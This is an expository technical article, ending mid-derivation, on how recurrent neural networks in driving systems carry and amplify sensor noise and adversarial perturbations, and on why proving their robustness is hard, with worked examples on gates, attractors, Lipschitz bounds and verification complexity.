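# Noise and adversarial sensitivity of recurrent networks in vehicle control, and the difficulty of certifying them

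## Recurrent networks in vehicle control and the meaning of a certificate

A recurrent neural network (RNN) computes each output from the current input and a state kept from earlier inputs, whereas a feedforward network uses only the current input. Engineers use RNNs in self-driving and driver-assistance systems, where the input is a stream of camera images or other sensor readings and the output may be a list of nearby road users, a forecast of their movements or a steering angle. An error in one reading can affect later outputs through the state, which makes it harder to prove that those outputs stay within safe limits.

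### One camera frame through a driving system

*A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) describes the conventional industrial design as modular, with separate programs for perception, localisation, planning and control that pass results down a chain. Suppose the car is approaching a parked van, with a cyclist just short of it. A detector draws a box around each road user in the front camera's image. A tracker matches the boxes with those from earlier frames to recognise the same cyclist and estimate his speed. A prediction module estimates where he will be in the next few seconds, a planner chooses a path that avoids him, and a controller turns the path into a steering angle and pedal positions. The alternative, end-to-end driving, trains one network to turn images into driving commands.

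A single frame is not enough for this, because it shows where the cyclist is but not how fast he is going. Once he is behind the van, a frame does not show him at all, and any sign that he means to pull out lies in how he was moving before. Tampuu and colleagues likewise note that a single image does not reveal speed or acceleration, and that past frames can help a driving network with briefly obscured objects and other drivers' behaviour. *TempBEV* (Monninger, Dokkadi and colleagues, 2024) adds distance, which one camera cannot measure directly. As the car moves, successive frames show the scene from different positions, much as a pair of eyes does.

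A speedometer can supply the car's own speed to a network without memory. However, Tampuu and colleagues report that networks given this input and trained to imitate human drivers can learn to predict the next speed from the current one alone, and then tend to remain stationary after stopping at a traffic light.

Any stage of a driving system can have memory. Monninger and colleagues surveyed thirty methods that turn camera images into a top-down grid of the scene. In the recurrent ones, the grid is the state, and the software shifts it at each step to compensate for the car's motion. *RCT-AD* (2026), an end-to-end driving system, keeps a separate state for every tracked object. In the end-to-end networks that Tampuu and colleagues reviewed, an image network was usually followed by a recurrent one, which produced the final output.

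The benefit can be large, though not every reported gain comes from memory. In *End-to-End Deep Learning for Steering Autonomous Vehicles Considering Temporal Dependencies*, Eraqi, Moustafa and Honer (2017) used a recurrent network to cut steering error by 35% against recent methods, and reported 87% more stable steering. They also changed how the network encodes the steering angle, so the gains can't be attributed to recurrence alone. *Exploring Recurrent Long-term Temporal Fusion for Multi-view 3D Perception* (2023) provides a cleaner comparison. Its recurrent system scored 54.8% on a standard measure of object tracking, 6.8 points above a single-frame baseline. This is evidence that memory helps, but it does not show that recurrence beats other ways of using past frames.

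### The recurrent update and the LSTM cell

Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, give the standard form of a recurrent network in two lines (with slightly different symbols for the output):

h_t = φ(W_h h_{t−1} + W_x x_t + b)

y_t = W_y h_t + b_y

Here x_t is the input at time step t, y_t is the output, and h_t is the hidden state, a vector that the network carries from one step to the next. Training sets the weight matrices W_h, W_x and W_y and the offsets b and b_y, which then stay the same at every step. The function φ acts on each component separately. Common choices are tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The computation starts from an initial state h_0, often all zeros.

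The term W_h h_{t−1} makes the network recurrent. If W_h were zero, the two lines would describe a feedforward network. Through this term, the first input affects h_1, which affects h_2, and so on to the end of the run. An error in the first input takes the same path, growing or fading depending on how W_h and φ transform it at each step.

Repeated multiplication causes trouble in training too, because the signal that adjusts the weights can shrink to almost nothing on its way back through many time steps. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019) presents the long short-term memory network (LSTM) as the remedy. An LSTM carries a second vector, the cell state c_t, and controls it with gates, which are learned factors between 0 and 1:

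c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · g_t

h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t)

The products are componentwise. The forget gate f_t sets how much of the old cell state is kept, and the input gate i_t sets how much of the candidate content g_t is added. The output gate o_t sets how much of the new cell state passes into h_t, which the rest of the network uses. Suppose one component of the old cell state is 0.8, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and the candidate is −0.2. The new value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.62.

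An LSTM computes all three gates and the candidate from x_t and h_{t−1}. A faulty input can therefore write a wrong value into the cell and, by changing the forget gate's value, alter how much of the correct older content remains.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler variant that blends old state and new content with a single factor. *RCT-AD* updates its per-object states similarly: h_{t+1} = γ_t h_t + (1 − γ_t) u_t, where u_t describes the object in the current frame and γ_t comes from a reliability score. When γ_t is 0.9, a bad frame supplies only a tenth of the new state. The memory's filtering effect therefore depends on the reliability score being right.

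### Recurrence, fixed windows and attention

Memory does not have to be recurrent. Monninger and colleagues separate two ways of building the current picture X_t from camera images U_t:

recurrent: X_t = f(U_t, X_{t−1})

fixed window: X_t = f(U_{t−k}, …, U_t)

A windowed method drops a corrupted frame once it is more than k steps old, but its computation grows with the number of frames. The longest window in the survey by Monninger and colleagues held 17 frames, or 8.5 seconds. A recurrent method needs the same amount of computation at every step, but has no fixed limit on how long an old frame can affect its state. Monninger and colleagues found both designs in wide use and no clear advantage for either. They also point out that the number of steps stated for a recurrent method applies only to training. On the road, the network runs continuously, possibly for much longer than any sequence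 it was trained on.

The two designs can overlap. *Learning On-Road Visual Control for Self-Driving Vehicles with Auxiliary Tasks* (2018) runs an LSTM over a sliding window of w frames, so the steering prediction depends only on those frames. According to the paper, a small w lets the network react faster but makes it more vulnerable to a sudden sensor failure, while a large w makes the steering smoother.

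Attention, a third way to use the past, compares the current input with each stored item and takes a weighted average of the items, giving more weight to those that match. It is a kind of fixed window if the store holds only the features of the last k frames, each computed independently, but not if the stored items are summaries computed with the help of older summaries. *MindVLA-U1* (2026), a driving model, reads the current frame together with a short queue of summaries of past frames. It writes each summary after reading the queue, so the system is recurrent, and traces of a frame can outlast the frame's own entry. *StreamTTT* (2026), a model for continuous video, explicitly combines a window with recurrence. It keeps recent frames in a sliding store and compresses everything older, with some loss, into a recurrent state of fixed size.

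The company comma.ai, which develops the driver-assistance software openpilot, replaced the recurrent network in its driving model, a GRU, with a fixed-length history in *openpilot 0.9.0*. It said it did this because GRUs learn a compressed summary of the past, which causes lag and slow reactions to sudden changes. The release notes give no measurements to support this, and the same release changed the training simulator and other parts of the model. By *openpilot 0.11*, the driving policy was a small transformer with two seconds of context at five frames per second. Control engineers still use recurrent networks. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) connects one that acts as the controller to another that models the machine under control.

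Their arrangement is a closed loop, in which the controller's output moves the machine and the machine's new position determines the controller's next input. Every vehicle on the road runs in a closed loop, even if its network has no memory, because a steering error at one moment changes what the camera sees at the next. Tests on recorded video are open-loop, since the network's output doesn't affect the recording, and their results can be a poor guide to driving performance. Tampuu and colleagues cite an experiment with 45 driving models in which mean squared error on recordings correlated only weakly (r = 0.39) with success in actual driving trials.

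### Noise and adversarial perturbations

The network receives x_t + δ_t, where x_t is the true input and δ_t is an error. The error is noise if nobody chose it. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025) lists ordinary causes: fog and snow blur or block camera images and make lidar (a laser range sensor) return sparse or noisy points. Researchers usually model noise as random and often sample it independently for each frame, but fog affects hundreds of frames in a row in much the same way.

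An adversarial perturbation is an error that someone chooses, within a size limit, to do the most harm. Tampuu and colleagues cite attacks that fooled perception networks with stickers on traffic signs and driver-assistance systems with images projected onto the road. The formal model usually lets an attacker change every pixel, but only slightly, so it doesn't cover attacks like stickers, which change a few pixels a great deal.

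For a sequence of N steps (the horizon), there are two common ways to state the limit. A per-step limit requires ‖δ_t‖ ≤ ε at every step, where the bars denote a measure of size such as the largest change to any component or the ordinary Euclidean length. A whole-sequence limit sets one budget for the entire run:

√(‖δ_1‖² + … + ‖δ_N‖²) ≤ ρ

A per-step limit and a whole-sequence budget of the same size can differ widely. Suppose the perturbation is measured by Euclidean length over N = 100 frames. An attacker with a per-step limit of 0.1 can use all of it on every frame, for a total of √100 × 0.1 = 1. An attacker with a whole-sequence budget of 0.1 can use it all on one frame or spread it evenly at 0.01 per frame. A guarantee against a budget of 0.1 thus covers far less than a guarantee against 0.1 at every step, though both might appear in a summary as "robust to 0.1".

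### What a certificate proves

A certificate is a proof that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated set. For a steering network, it might guarantee that for every sequence that differs from a given recording by at most ε per step, the steering angle at step 20 stays within two degrees of its original value. Testing can refute such a claim by finding a violation, but it cannot prove the claim, because even a million tests leave some inputs untried. There are also statistical certificates, which are based on samples and hold with a stated confidence.

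*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines soundness and completeness, the two properties by which researchers judge a proof method. A method is sound if its proofs are valid and its counterexamples genuine. It is complete if it produces a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. An unsound method may certify an unsafe network, which a sound method never does, but a sound method that is incomplete may fail to certify a safe network.

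Interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper bound through each operation, can fail to prove a true claim. Suppose that x lies between −1 and 1 and a network computes y = x − x, which is always 0. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated and finds only that y lies between −2 and 2, so it cannot prove that y stays between −1 and 1. Splitting the input range at zero gives bounds of −1 and 1 for each half, which proves the claim. Branch and bound works this way, splitting the problem into pieces until a fast method can decide each one. For ReLU networks, a widely studied class, it can be both sound and complete, but the number of pieces may become very large. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) notes that the exact problem for these networks is NP-complete, which means that every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

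Another kind of guarantee bounds sensitivity with a single number. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if

‖f(v_2) − f(v_1)‖ ≤ L ‖v_2 − v_1‖ for all inputs v_1 and v_2.

The output then never changes by more than L times the change in the input. Comparing sampled pairs of inputs gives only a lower bound on L, but a certificate needs an upper bound. Hamelbeck and Schiffer apply the definition to a recurrent network by taking v to be the whole input sequence together with the initial hidden state, and f(v) to be the output at the last step. A perturbation of the whole sequence with Euclidean length at most ρ therefore moves the final output by at most Lρ. If the limit instead applies to each step, so that each input changes by at most ε in Euclidean length and the initial state is unchanged, the bound over N steps is L√N ε. With L = 2, ε = 0.05 and N = 100, this bound is 1, and it doubles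 when there are four times as many steps, even if L stays the same.

All these proofs concern a mathematical network that computes with exact numbers, but the computer in a car rounds them. *No Soundness in the Real World* argues that a proof about the ideal network need not hold for the deployed one, and constructs networks whose classifications flip in a particular computing environment. The proving software can also fail. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that earlier certifiers were unsound in ways an attacker could exploit. Some relied on approximate algorithms that do not guarantee a valid bound. Tobler and colleagues therefore wrote a certifier and proved the program correct.

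### Approval by an authority

In vehicle regulation, certification is instead a declaration by an authority, or in some countries the manufacturer, that a vehicle meets the legal requirements. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, show that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk and monitor performance after deployment. The driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human. A record on GlobalAutoRegs of the forum's March session describes the draft rules as relying less on strict pass/fail tests than on safety management, in-service monitoring and a safety case (an evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough).

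The rules exist in two legal forms. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* says that countries in a 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals, while a 1998 agreement, which the United States and China use, has no mutual recognition. It quotes an official who expects the rules to take force in January 2027, but WAM's report says they will take force in roughly one month.

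Unlike an authority's approval, which covers a whole vehicle and accepts some risk, a mathematical certificate covers one network and holds without exception, but only for the inputs its author specified. A manufacturer could include such a proof in a safety case alongside track tests and road trials, but the authority would still have to judge whether those inputs resemble what the camera records on the road.

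## Theory of how a hidden state carries and amplifies a perturbation

Whether an error in the hidden state grows or fades depends on the recurrent weights and on the slope of the activation function φ at the inputs it receives. For small errors, the chain rule gives a formula for this growth or decay.

### One error followed through time

Write s_t = W_h h_{t−1} + W_x x_t + b for the sum inside φ, so that h_t = φ(s_t), and let D_t be the diagonal matrix of the slopes of φ at the components of s_t. A small input error δ_t changes s_t by W_x δ_t and so changes h_t by about D_t W_x δ_t. At the next step this change passes through W_h and then through the new slopes, which multiplies it by D_{t+1} W_h. Every further step adds another factor of this kind. By step T the change in the state is approximately

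Δh_T ≈ (D_T W_h)(D_{T−1} W_h) ⋯ (D_{t+1} W_h) D_t W_x δ_t

Each factor D_k W_h is a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of one state with respect to the previous state. *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues, 2020) uses the same matrices to carry a perturbation of the state forward in time. If every frame contains a small error, the total change is roughly the sum of the changes caused by each frame's error.

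Every factor contains the same W_h, but the slope of the activation function can differ between factors. The slope of tanh is 1 at zero and close to 0 for large positive or negative inputs, and the slope of ReLU is either 0 or 1. The same network can therefore amplify an error on one stretch of road and suppress it on another.

Every step multiplies the length of the error by at most γ‖W_h‖, where γ is the steepest slope φ can have and ‖W_h‖ is the largest factor by which W_h can lengthen any vector. The value of γ is 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid, the S-shaped function that produces gate values. If γ‖W_h‖ is 0.9, at most about 12% of the original change in the state remains after 20 steps. If it is above 1, the error can grow but does not have to.

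Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, state this condition in terms of the largest eigenvalue of W_h, although their proof bounds its norm ‖W_h‖. The two agree for symmetric matrices but not in general. Take a network with two units and

W_h = [2, −4; 1, −2]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Both eigenvalues are zero, and in a linear network every perturbation of the state vanishes after two steps, though some grow fivefold on the first. In a ReLU network the outcome can be quite different. While the second unit is off and the first is on, the first unit doubles its own error at every step. The eigenvalues of W_h alone are thus no guarantee against growth.

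### Exploding gradients and Lyapunov exponents

To find how an error at step T depends on the state at an earlier step t, the training algorithm multiplies derivatives backwards through the same Jacobians, from T to t. Vogt and colleagues point out that this backward product is the transpose of the forward one. The two products therefore have the same singular values, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along its main directions. If the product grows with the number of steps, the gradient can grow with it, which is the exploding gradient problem. If the product shrinks, the gradient from distant steps vanishes.

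To deal with exploding gradients, Pascanu and colleagues proposed gradient clipping, which scales the gradient down when it exceeds a threshold. Clipping keeps a training update from changing the weights too much, but it does not change how the network responds to its inputs, so a network that trained smoothly may still amplify sensor errors. An attacker who knows the weights can also use the gradient with respect to the inputs to find which small change to each frame does the most harm.

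Lyapunov exponents express growth over a long run as an average rate. In Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021), in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, the largest exponent is

λ = lim (1/T) ln ‖J_T J_{T−1} ⋯ J_2‖ as T → ∞

where J_k is the Jacobian at step k. An error that grows by 5% per step has λ = ln 1.05 ≈ 0.049 and doubles about every 14 steps. One that shrinks by 10% per step has λ = ln 0.9 ≈ −0.105 and halves about every 6.6 steps. A positive exponent means that almost identical states separate exponentially, which is a necessary condition for chaos.

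Mikhaeil and colleagues proved that the effect of an early state vanishes exponentially when a network settles into a stable fixed point or cycle, and explodes along almost every path when the network is chaotic. Their proofs cover LSTMs and GRUs as well as plain recurrent networks, so gates alone do not rule out chaos.

To compute the Lyapunov exponents, Vogt and colleagues start with a set of perpendicular directions. At each step, they multiply the directions by the Jacobian, record how much each one stretches, and make them perpendicular again. They then average the logarithms of each direction's stretches over all the steps. For LSTMs trained to predict text and human motion, they used ten input sequences of 100 steps, and the calculation took about 4% of the training time.

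A negative Lyapunov exponent is limited evidence of robustness because it describes an average over an endless run, and an error may grow for a second or two before it fades. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) uses exponents computed over a fixed period as a local measure of vulnerability to adversarial inputs. It studies networks whose state changes continuously, but the calculation also applies to networks that update in steps, where ln ‖J_T ⋯ J_1‖ / T can be positive at T = 20 even if its limit as T grows is negative.

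The exponents also depend on the inputs. According to Vogt and colleagues, the theory for input-driven networks assumes that the inputs come from a fixed distribution. An exponent measured on clear daytime recordings may not hold in fog, and an attacker can choose inputs that follow no fixed distribution.

### A steady offset and random noise

The simplest recurrent network has one number as its state and no activation function:

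h_t = a·h_{t−1} + x_t, with h_0 = 0

Every Jacobian is then a, and substituting each state into the next gives

h_T = x_T + a·x_{T−1} + a²·x_{T−2} + … + a^{T−1}·x_1

If every reading is too high by the same amount c, the errors all push the state in the same direction and add up to c(1 − a^T)/(1 − a), which approaches 10c when a = 0.9. If the errors are instead independent and random, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, they partly cancel. Their variances add, so the standard deviation of the error in the state is σ√((1 − a^{2T})/(1 − a²)), which approaches about 2.3σ for the same a.

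These are the factors after 50 steps:

| Value of a | One error, at the first step | Constant offset | Independent noise (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.006 | 9.9 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 7.1 |
| 1.05 | 10.9 | 209 | 36 |

The last two factors have almost reached their limits for a = 0.9, but they have no limit for a = 1 and a = 1.05.

A constant offset is the worst attack possible here under a per-step limit, because every power of 0.9 is positive. With a = −0.9, a constant offset would largely cancel itself, so the attacker would alternate its sign to reach the factor of 10. In a network with many units, the attacker chooses each frame's error so that the later Jacobians carry all the errors in the same harmful direction. Random noise lines up like this only by chance. If it is Gaussian with σ = c, the state error exceeds 10c on about one step in 77,000, or roughly one step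 per hour at 20 frames a second.

The advantage comes from the errors agreeing over time, whatever their cause. A camera mounted at a slightly wrong angle also produces a steady offset, and fog can produce a nearly steady one. A test that adds independent random noise to each frame will miss most of this effect.

If the limit applies to the whole sequence, an attacker does better by concentrating on recent frames, whose errors have had less time to fade, than by adding a constant offset. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) gives the general rule for state space models, which are recurrent models with a linear state update. The worst perturbation of a given Euclidean length points along the leading singular vector of the map from inputs to outputs, and its effect is that length times the largest singular value. For the one-number network with a = 0.9,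 the largest singular value is about 2.3, so a perturbation of length ρ can move the state by at most about 2.3ρ.

This is also the network's Lipschitz constant when the initial state is fixed. Multiplying it by √N ε, the conversion for a per-step limit, gives a bound of 23ε over 100 steps, but the true worst case is 10ε. The conversion is loose because it also allows attacks that perturb the early frames less and the last few by more than ε, which a per-step limit forbids.

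With a = 1.05, the Lipschitz constant is about 36 at 50 steps and keeps rising. Hamelbeck and Schiffer note that, for recurrent networks in general, no finite Lipschitz constant holds for every horizon if feedback keeps amplifying a perturbation. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* likewise derives an error bound that grows exponentially with input length when the model is unstable, though it calls the bound conservative.

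Clean frames between attacked ones give the state time to recover. With a = 0.9 and an offset on every second frame, the error still reaches 5.3 times the offset. With an offset on every tenth frame, it peaks at 1.5 times the offset and falls to 0.6 times before the next attack. *ARB4WM* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated control tasks for agents with a recurrent world model, a network that learns to predict how its surroundings will respond. Attacks on every other frame still caused substantial harm, but frequent clean observations partly restored the state.

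*ARB4WM* also found that attacks in the first half of a run had different effects from attacks in the second half, and it attributes this to the recurrent state. That comparison does not isolate the effect of memory, because the agent acts in a closed loop and an early attack also leaves more time for the consequences of a wrong movement to build up.

### Averaging

A small change to the one-number network turns it into a noise filter:

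h_t = 0.9·h_{t−1} + 0.1·x_t

This is a running average in which each reading counts for 10% less than the one after it. The Jacobian is still 0.9, but each input is now multiplied by 0.1. Independent noise shrinks to about 0.23 of its original standard deviation, and a constant offset passes through unchanged.

A system without memory that passed on x_t unchanged would let both independent noise and a steady attack through at full size. The filter is much better against independent noise and no worse against a steady attack while it lasts. It also reduces the effect of a single bad frame. However, when an attack stops, the system without memory is free of the error immediately, while the filter still holds about half of it seven frames later.

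The filter does the same computation as the earlier network with a = 0.9, in different units. That network multiplied noise by 2.3 and a steady true signal by 10, so the noise fell relative to the signal by the same factor as in the filter. The size of an error in the hidden state means little until it is compared with the size of the signal there or followed through W_y to the steering angle.

Averaging adds delay, which comma.ai also complained about in its GRU. When the true input jumps to a new value, the filter takes 22 frames to cover 90% of the change, or 1.1 seconds at 20 frames a second.

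### Latching

Since tanh keeps the state between −1 and 1, an error cannot grow forever. It can still grow until it changes the outcome. Consider

h_t = tanh(2·h_{t−1})

Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line of slope 1, and each step nearly doubles the state. Starting from +0.01, the state passes through 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.31, 0.55 and 0.80, and settles near +0.96. Starting from −0.01, it settles near −0.96. The initial difference of 0.02 grows to about 1.9.

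The two end points are attractors, meaning that nearby states move towards them. Close to either one, each step shrinks an error to about a sixth of its size, so the network is very insensitive there. It is very sensitive near zero, the boundary between the two basins of attraction (the sets of starting states that lead to each attractor). Pascanu and colleagues explain that a tiny change in the state at such a boundary produces a large change later, and show that crossing one is enough to make gradients explode.

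The Jacobian product can miss this change. Along the path that starts at +0.01, the product rises to about 39 after six steps, then falls to 0.28 after ten because the state has reached the flat part of tanh. Multiplying 0.28 by the initial difference of 0.02 gives a predicted final difference of 0.006. The actual difference is more than 300 times as large because the two starting points lie on opposite sides of the boundary. A small gradient at the end of a run is therefore poor evidence that no perturbation could have changed the result.

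Latching also protects information. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, analysed this unit with an input added inside the tanh:

h_t = tanh(w·h_{t−1} + u_t)

When the recurrent weight w is above 1, there is a threshold below which an input never changes the sign of a latched state, however long it lasts. For w = 2, the threshold is about 0.53. If the state starts at −0.96, a steady input of 0.5 only moves it to about −0.80, and it returns when the input stops. A steady input of 0.6 makes the state positive on the twelfth step, and once the input stops the state moves on to +0.96 and stays there. An input lasting a single frame would have to exceed 1.9 to do the same. Sustaining an input therefore still lets an attacker use a smaller one, but it must be above the threshold to flip the state.

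Raising w to 3 raises the threshold to about 1.3. A wrong value then becomes just as hard to dislodge as a right one.

*State-Denoised Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) uses attractors to remove noise from the hidden state. Its networks outperformed an ordinary recurrent network on a range of tasks. They also outperformed a version that had attractors but lacked their extra training objective, so attractors alone did not produce the full gain.

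Trained networks do not always return quickly to a stable pattern after a perturbation. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) added random noise only to the hidden states of networks trained to play maze and video games. In two of the games, the state could wander for a long time before it approached a stable pattern. The paper suggests that these games require constant reaction to new events, so a regular cycle has little opportunity to form. Because the noise went directly into the state, the experiment tests recovery but not how easily a sensor error would reach the state.

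### Gates

If an old error in an LSTM's cell state, c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · g_t, does not affect the gates or the candidate g_t, only the forget gate f_t changes it. A forget gate of 0.99 halves the error in about 69 steps, or 3.4 seconds at 20 frames a second. At 0.9 this takes fewer than 7 steps, and at 0.999 it takes 693 steps, or about 35 seconds.

An LSTM can accumulate new errors while keeping old ones because its forget and input gates are separate. With a forget gate of 0.99 and an input gate of 1, a constant error in the candidate builds up to 100 times its original size. A GRU that keeps 99% of its old state gives the new candidate a weight of only 1%. If these weights stay fixed, the GRU averages the candidates over time, which leaves a constant error at its original size and reduces independent noise to about 7% of its original size.

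The LSTM's output can hide such a build-up. The rest of the network receives tanh(c_t), which is almost the same for a cell value of 3 as for a value of 20. But with a forget gate of 0.99, a value of 20 takes about 300 steps to fall to 1 even if nothing is added, or 15 seconds at 20 frames a second.

Input errors change the gates too. To first order, an error in the current frame changes the cell by

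Δc_t ≈ Δf_t · c_{t−1} + Δi_t · g_t + i_t · Δg_t

The last term is a wrong value written into memory, much as in a plain recurrent network. The middle term lets in too much or too little new content. The first term multiplies the change in the forget gate by the stored content, so the same change does more damage when the cell holds a larger value. If the forget gate drops from 0.99 to 0.5 for one frame, the cell loses about half its content, and returning the gate to 0.99 on the next frame does not restore it. The network has to observe the lost information again, which is impossible while the cyclist is behind the van.

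Gates near 0 or 1 are fairly hard to change because the sigmoid is almost flat there. A forget gate of 0.99 has a sigmoid input of about 4.6, and lowering that input by 1 reduces the gate only to 0.973. If the change persists, though, the half-life of the memory drops from 69 steps to about 26. An attacker can also raise the forget gate so that an earlier false detection lasts longer.

These half-lives account only for the direct path through the cell. An error in the cell also changes the output h_t, which affects every gate at the next step. *Gradient Flossing* (Engelken, 2023) therefore treats an LSTM layer with N units as having 2N state variables, N for the cell and N for the output, with a Jacobian that covers both. The product of these Jacobians over time steps can grow even if every forget gate is below 1.

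### Long memory and fast forgetting

A network can retain a reading for a long time only if its state has directions along which the Jacobian product does not shrink quickly. An error along those directions lasts just as long.

Engelken's method makes this kind of memory easier to train by adjusting the weights to push selected Lyapunov exponents towards zero, so that signals along the corresponding directions neither explode nor vanish. With this adjustment, networks learned tasks with longer gaps between cause and effect. Engelken measured learning, not resistance to noise, and an exponent of zero can also let errors accumulate. The one-number network with a = 1 has an exponent of exactly zero and keeps every past input at full strength. After 50 steps, a constant offset in its input has therefore accumulated to 50 times its original size, and independent noise to about seven times its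 size at a single step.

Attractors keep small errors from accumulating by pulling the state back at each step. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi proved that if each step shrinks differences to at most λ times their size in a region of radius d around the undisturbed path, input errors no larger than (1 − λ)d cannot push the state out of that region. With λ = 0.9, the largest possible error in the state is again 10 times the input error. They also showed that this contraction makes the derivative of the present state with respect to early states vanish, so gradient-based training can hardly learn what to store. In their experiments with a single latching unit, which had to retain what it received in the first three of 20 steps, training rarely succeeded when the noise was large or the initial self-connection w was weak.

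An attractor also pulls together states that should stay distinct. A pair of attractors can record whether a cyclist is present, but it would round his speed, which varies continuously, to one of two values. If the whole network were contracting, it could not latch at all, because the starts at +0.01 and −0.01 would have to converge to the same state.

In *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies*, El Hihi and Bengio combined units that change slowly with units that change quickly. The fast units can react to a sudden change while the slow ones keep older information. On a task that required remembering a short pattern through up to 100 noisy steps, adding slower levels reduced the classification error. This is only a partial solution, because an error that reaches the slow units still stays there for a long time.

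Gates let the network vary how much it forgets from frame to frame, which a fixed value of a cannot do. Suppose the van hides the cyclist for three seconds, or 60 frames at 20 frames a second. To keep at least half of the stored signal, the forget gate has to average at least 0.9885 over those frames. If a reflection in the last clear frame looked like a cyclist, the same gate values preserve at least half of that error too. To keep the real cyclist and drop the false one, the network needs evidence that separates them, such as a clear view of an empty road beyond the van. That evidence has to come through the same sensors that picked up the reflection.

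## Theory of why hidden state makes proof harder

If a feedforward network steers from one frame, a proof that covers every allowed frame holds at any moment of the drive. A proof about a recurrent network must also account for how the hidden state changes over time.

### The size of the unrolled network

The direct way to verify a recurrent network is to unroll it, copying it once per time step and connecting each copy's hidden state to the next copy. The result is a feedforward network that takes the whole input sequence at once and gives the same outputs. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, calculate that unrolling a network with n memory units over t steps adds (t − 1)·n nodes. For 64 units and 200 steps, or ten seconds at 20 frames a second, that is 199 × 64 = 12,736 extra nodes. The input also grows from one frame to 200,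 each with its own possible error.

Size matters because of how exact verifiers handle ReLU units. Each unit either passes its input through (on) or outputs zero (off). Once the on/off pattern is fixed, the problem is linear, and linear programming can quickly determine whether any allowed input violates the claim. But a verifier may have to try both settings of every unit that the input bounds don't fix as on or off. Twenty such units have about a million possible patterns, and forty have about a trillion. If each time step adds only two such units, there are forty after twenty steps.

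In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) explains the difficulty using 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "A or B or C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − C) is 1 if that clause holds and 0 if it does not. A network can add up these results for all the clauses. It can also rule out values between 0 and 1, because ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5 is zero only when r is 0 or 1. The network can then output the full number of clauses only if the 3SAT problem has a solution. Since 3SAT is NP-complete, a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would provide a fast way to solve every problem in NP.

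This difficulty arises even without memory. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) found it in feedforward networks with a single layer and corrected an error in the original proof that the problem is in NP. According to *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), counting the violating inputs is #P-hard even when a recurrent network runs for only one step.

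Verifying a recurrent ReLU network over a fixed horizon stays in the same complexity class, provided that the problem description is at least as long as the run, as it is when the unrolled network is written out. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that the problem is NP-complete for a ReLU network with at most four units per layer that runs repeatedly on its own output. Using the same weights at every step therefore does not make the worst case easy. But the complexity class is a poor guide to how long a particular proof takes, and unrolling over 200 steps makes the instance about 200 times as large as a single step.

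A feedforward network that reads a window of 200 frames has as many inputs as a recurrent network unrolled over the same frames, but it can process them in parallel. The recurrent network processes them in sequence, so it becomes very deep when unrolled. Bournez and colleagues note that depth dominates the running time of exact verifiers in practice, though they add that their worst-case result does not explain how verifiers behave on trained networks.

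### Runs without a time limit

Complexity theory measures running time against the length of the problem's description. A horizon of 72,000 steps, one hour at 20 frames a second, takes only five digits to write, but unrolling 64 units over that many steps adds about 4.6 million nodes. Bournez and colleagues showed that the problem is NEXP-complete when the horizon is written as an ordinary number. NEXP is provably larger than NP and includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to check. If the horizon has no limit, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm gives the right answer for every network.

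Hidden state makes proof harder because a recurrent network can act as a general-purpose computer. Siegelmann and Sontag proved this in the early 1990s by showing how networks that calculate with exact fractions can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a finite list of internal states and an endless tape of 0s and 1s. At each step it reads the symbol under its head, may replace it, and moves one cell left or right.

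The simulation stores a whole tape in one number. Ordinary binary fractions do not work, as Bournez and colleagues explain, because 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number and so two different tapes would have the same code. The first bit also jumps from 0 to 1 at one half, whereas a ReLU network's output changes continuously. The solution is to write the number in base 4 and use only two digits, 1 for the symbol 0 and 3 for the symbol 1. The tape 1, 0, 1 becomes 0.313 in base 4, or

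x = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375

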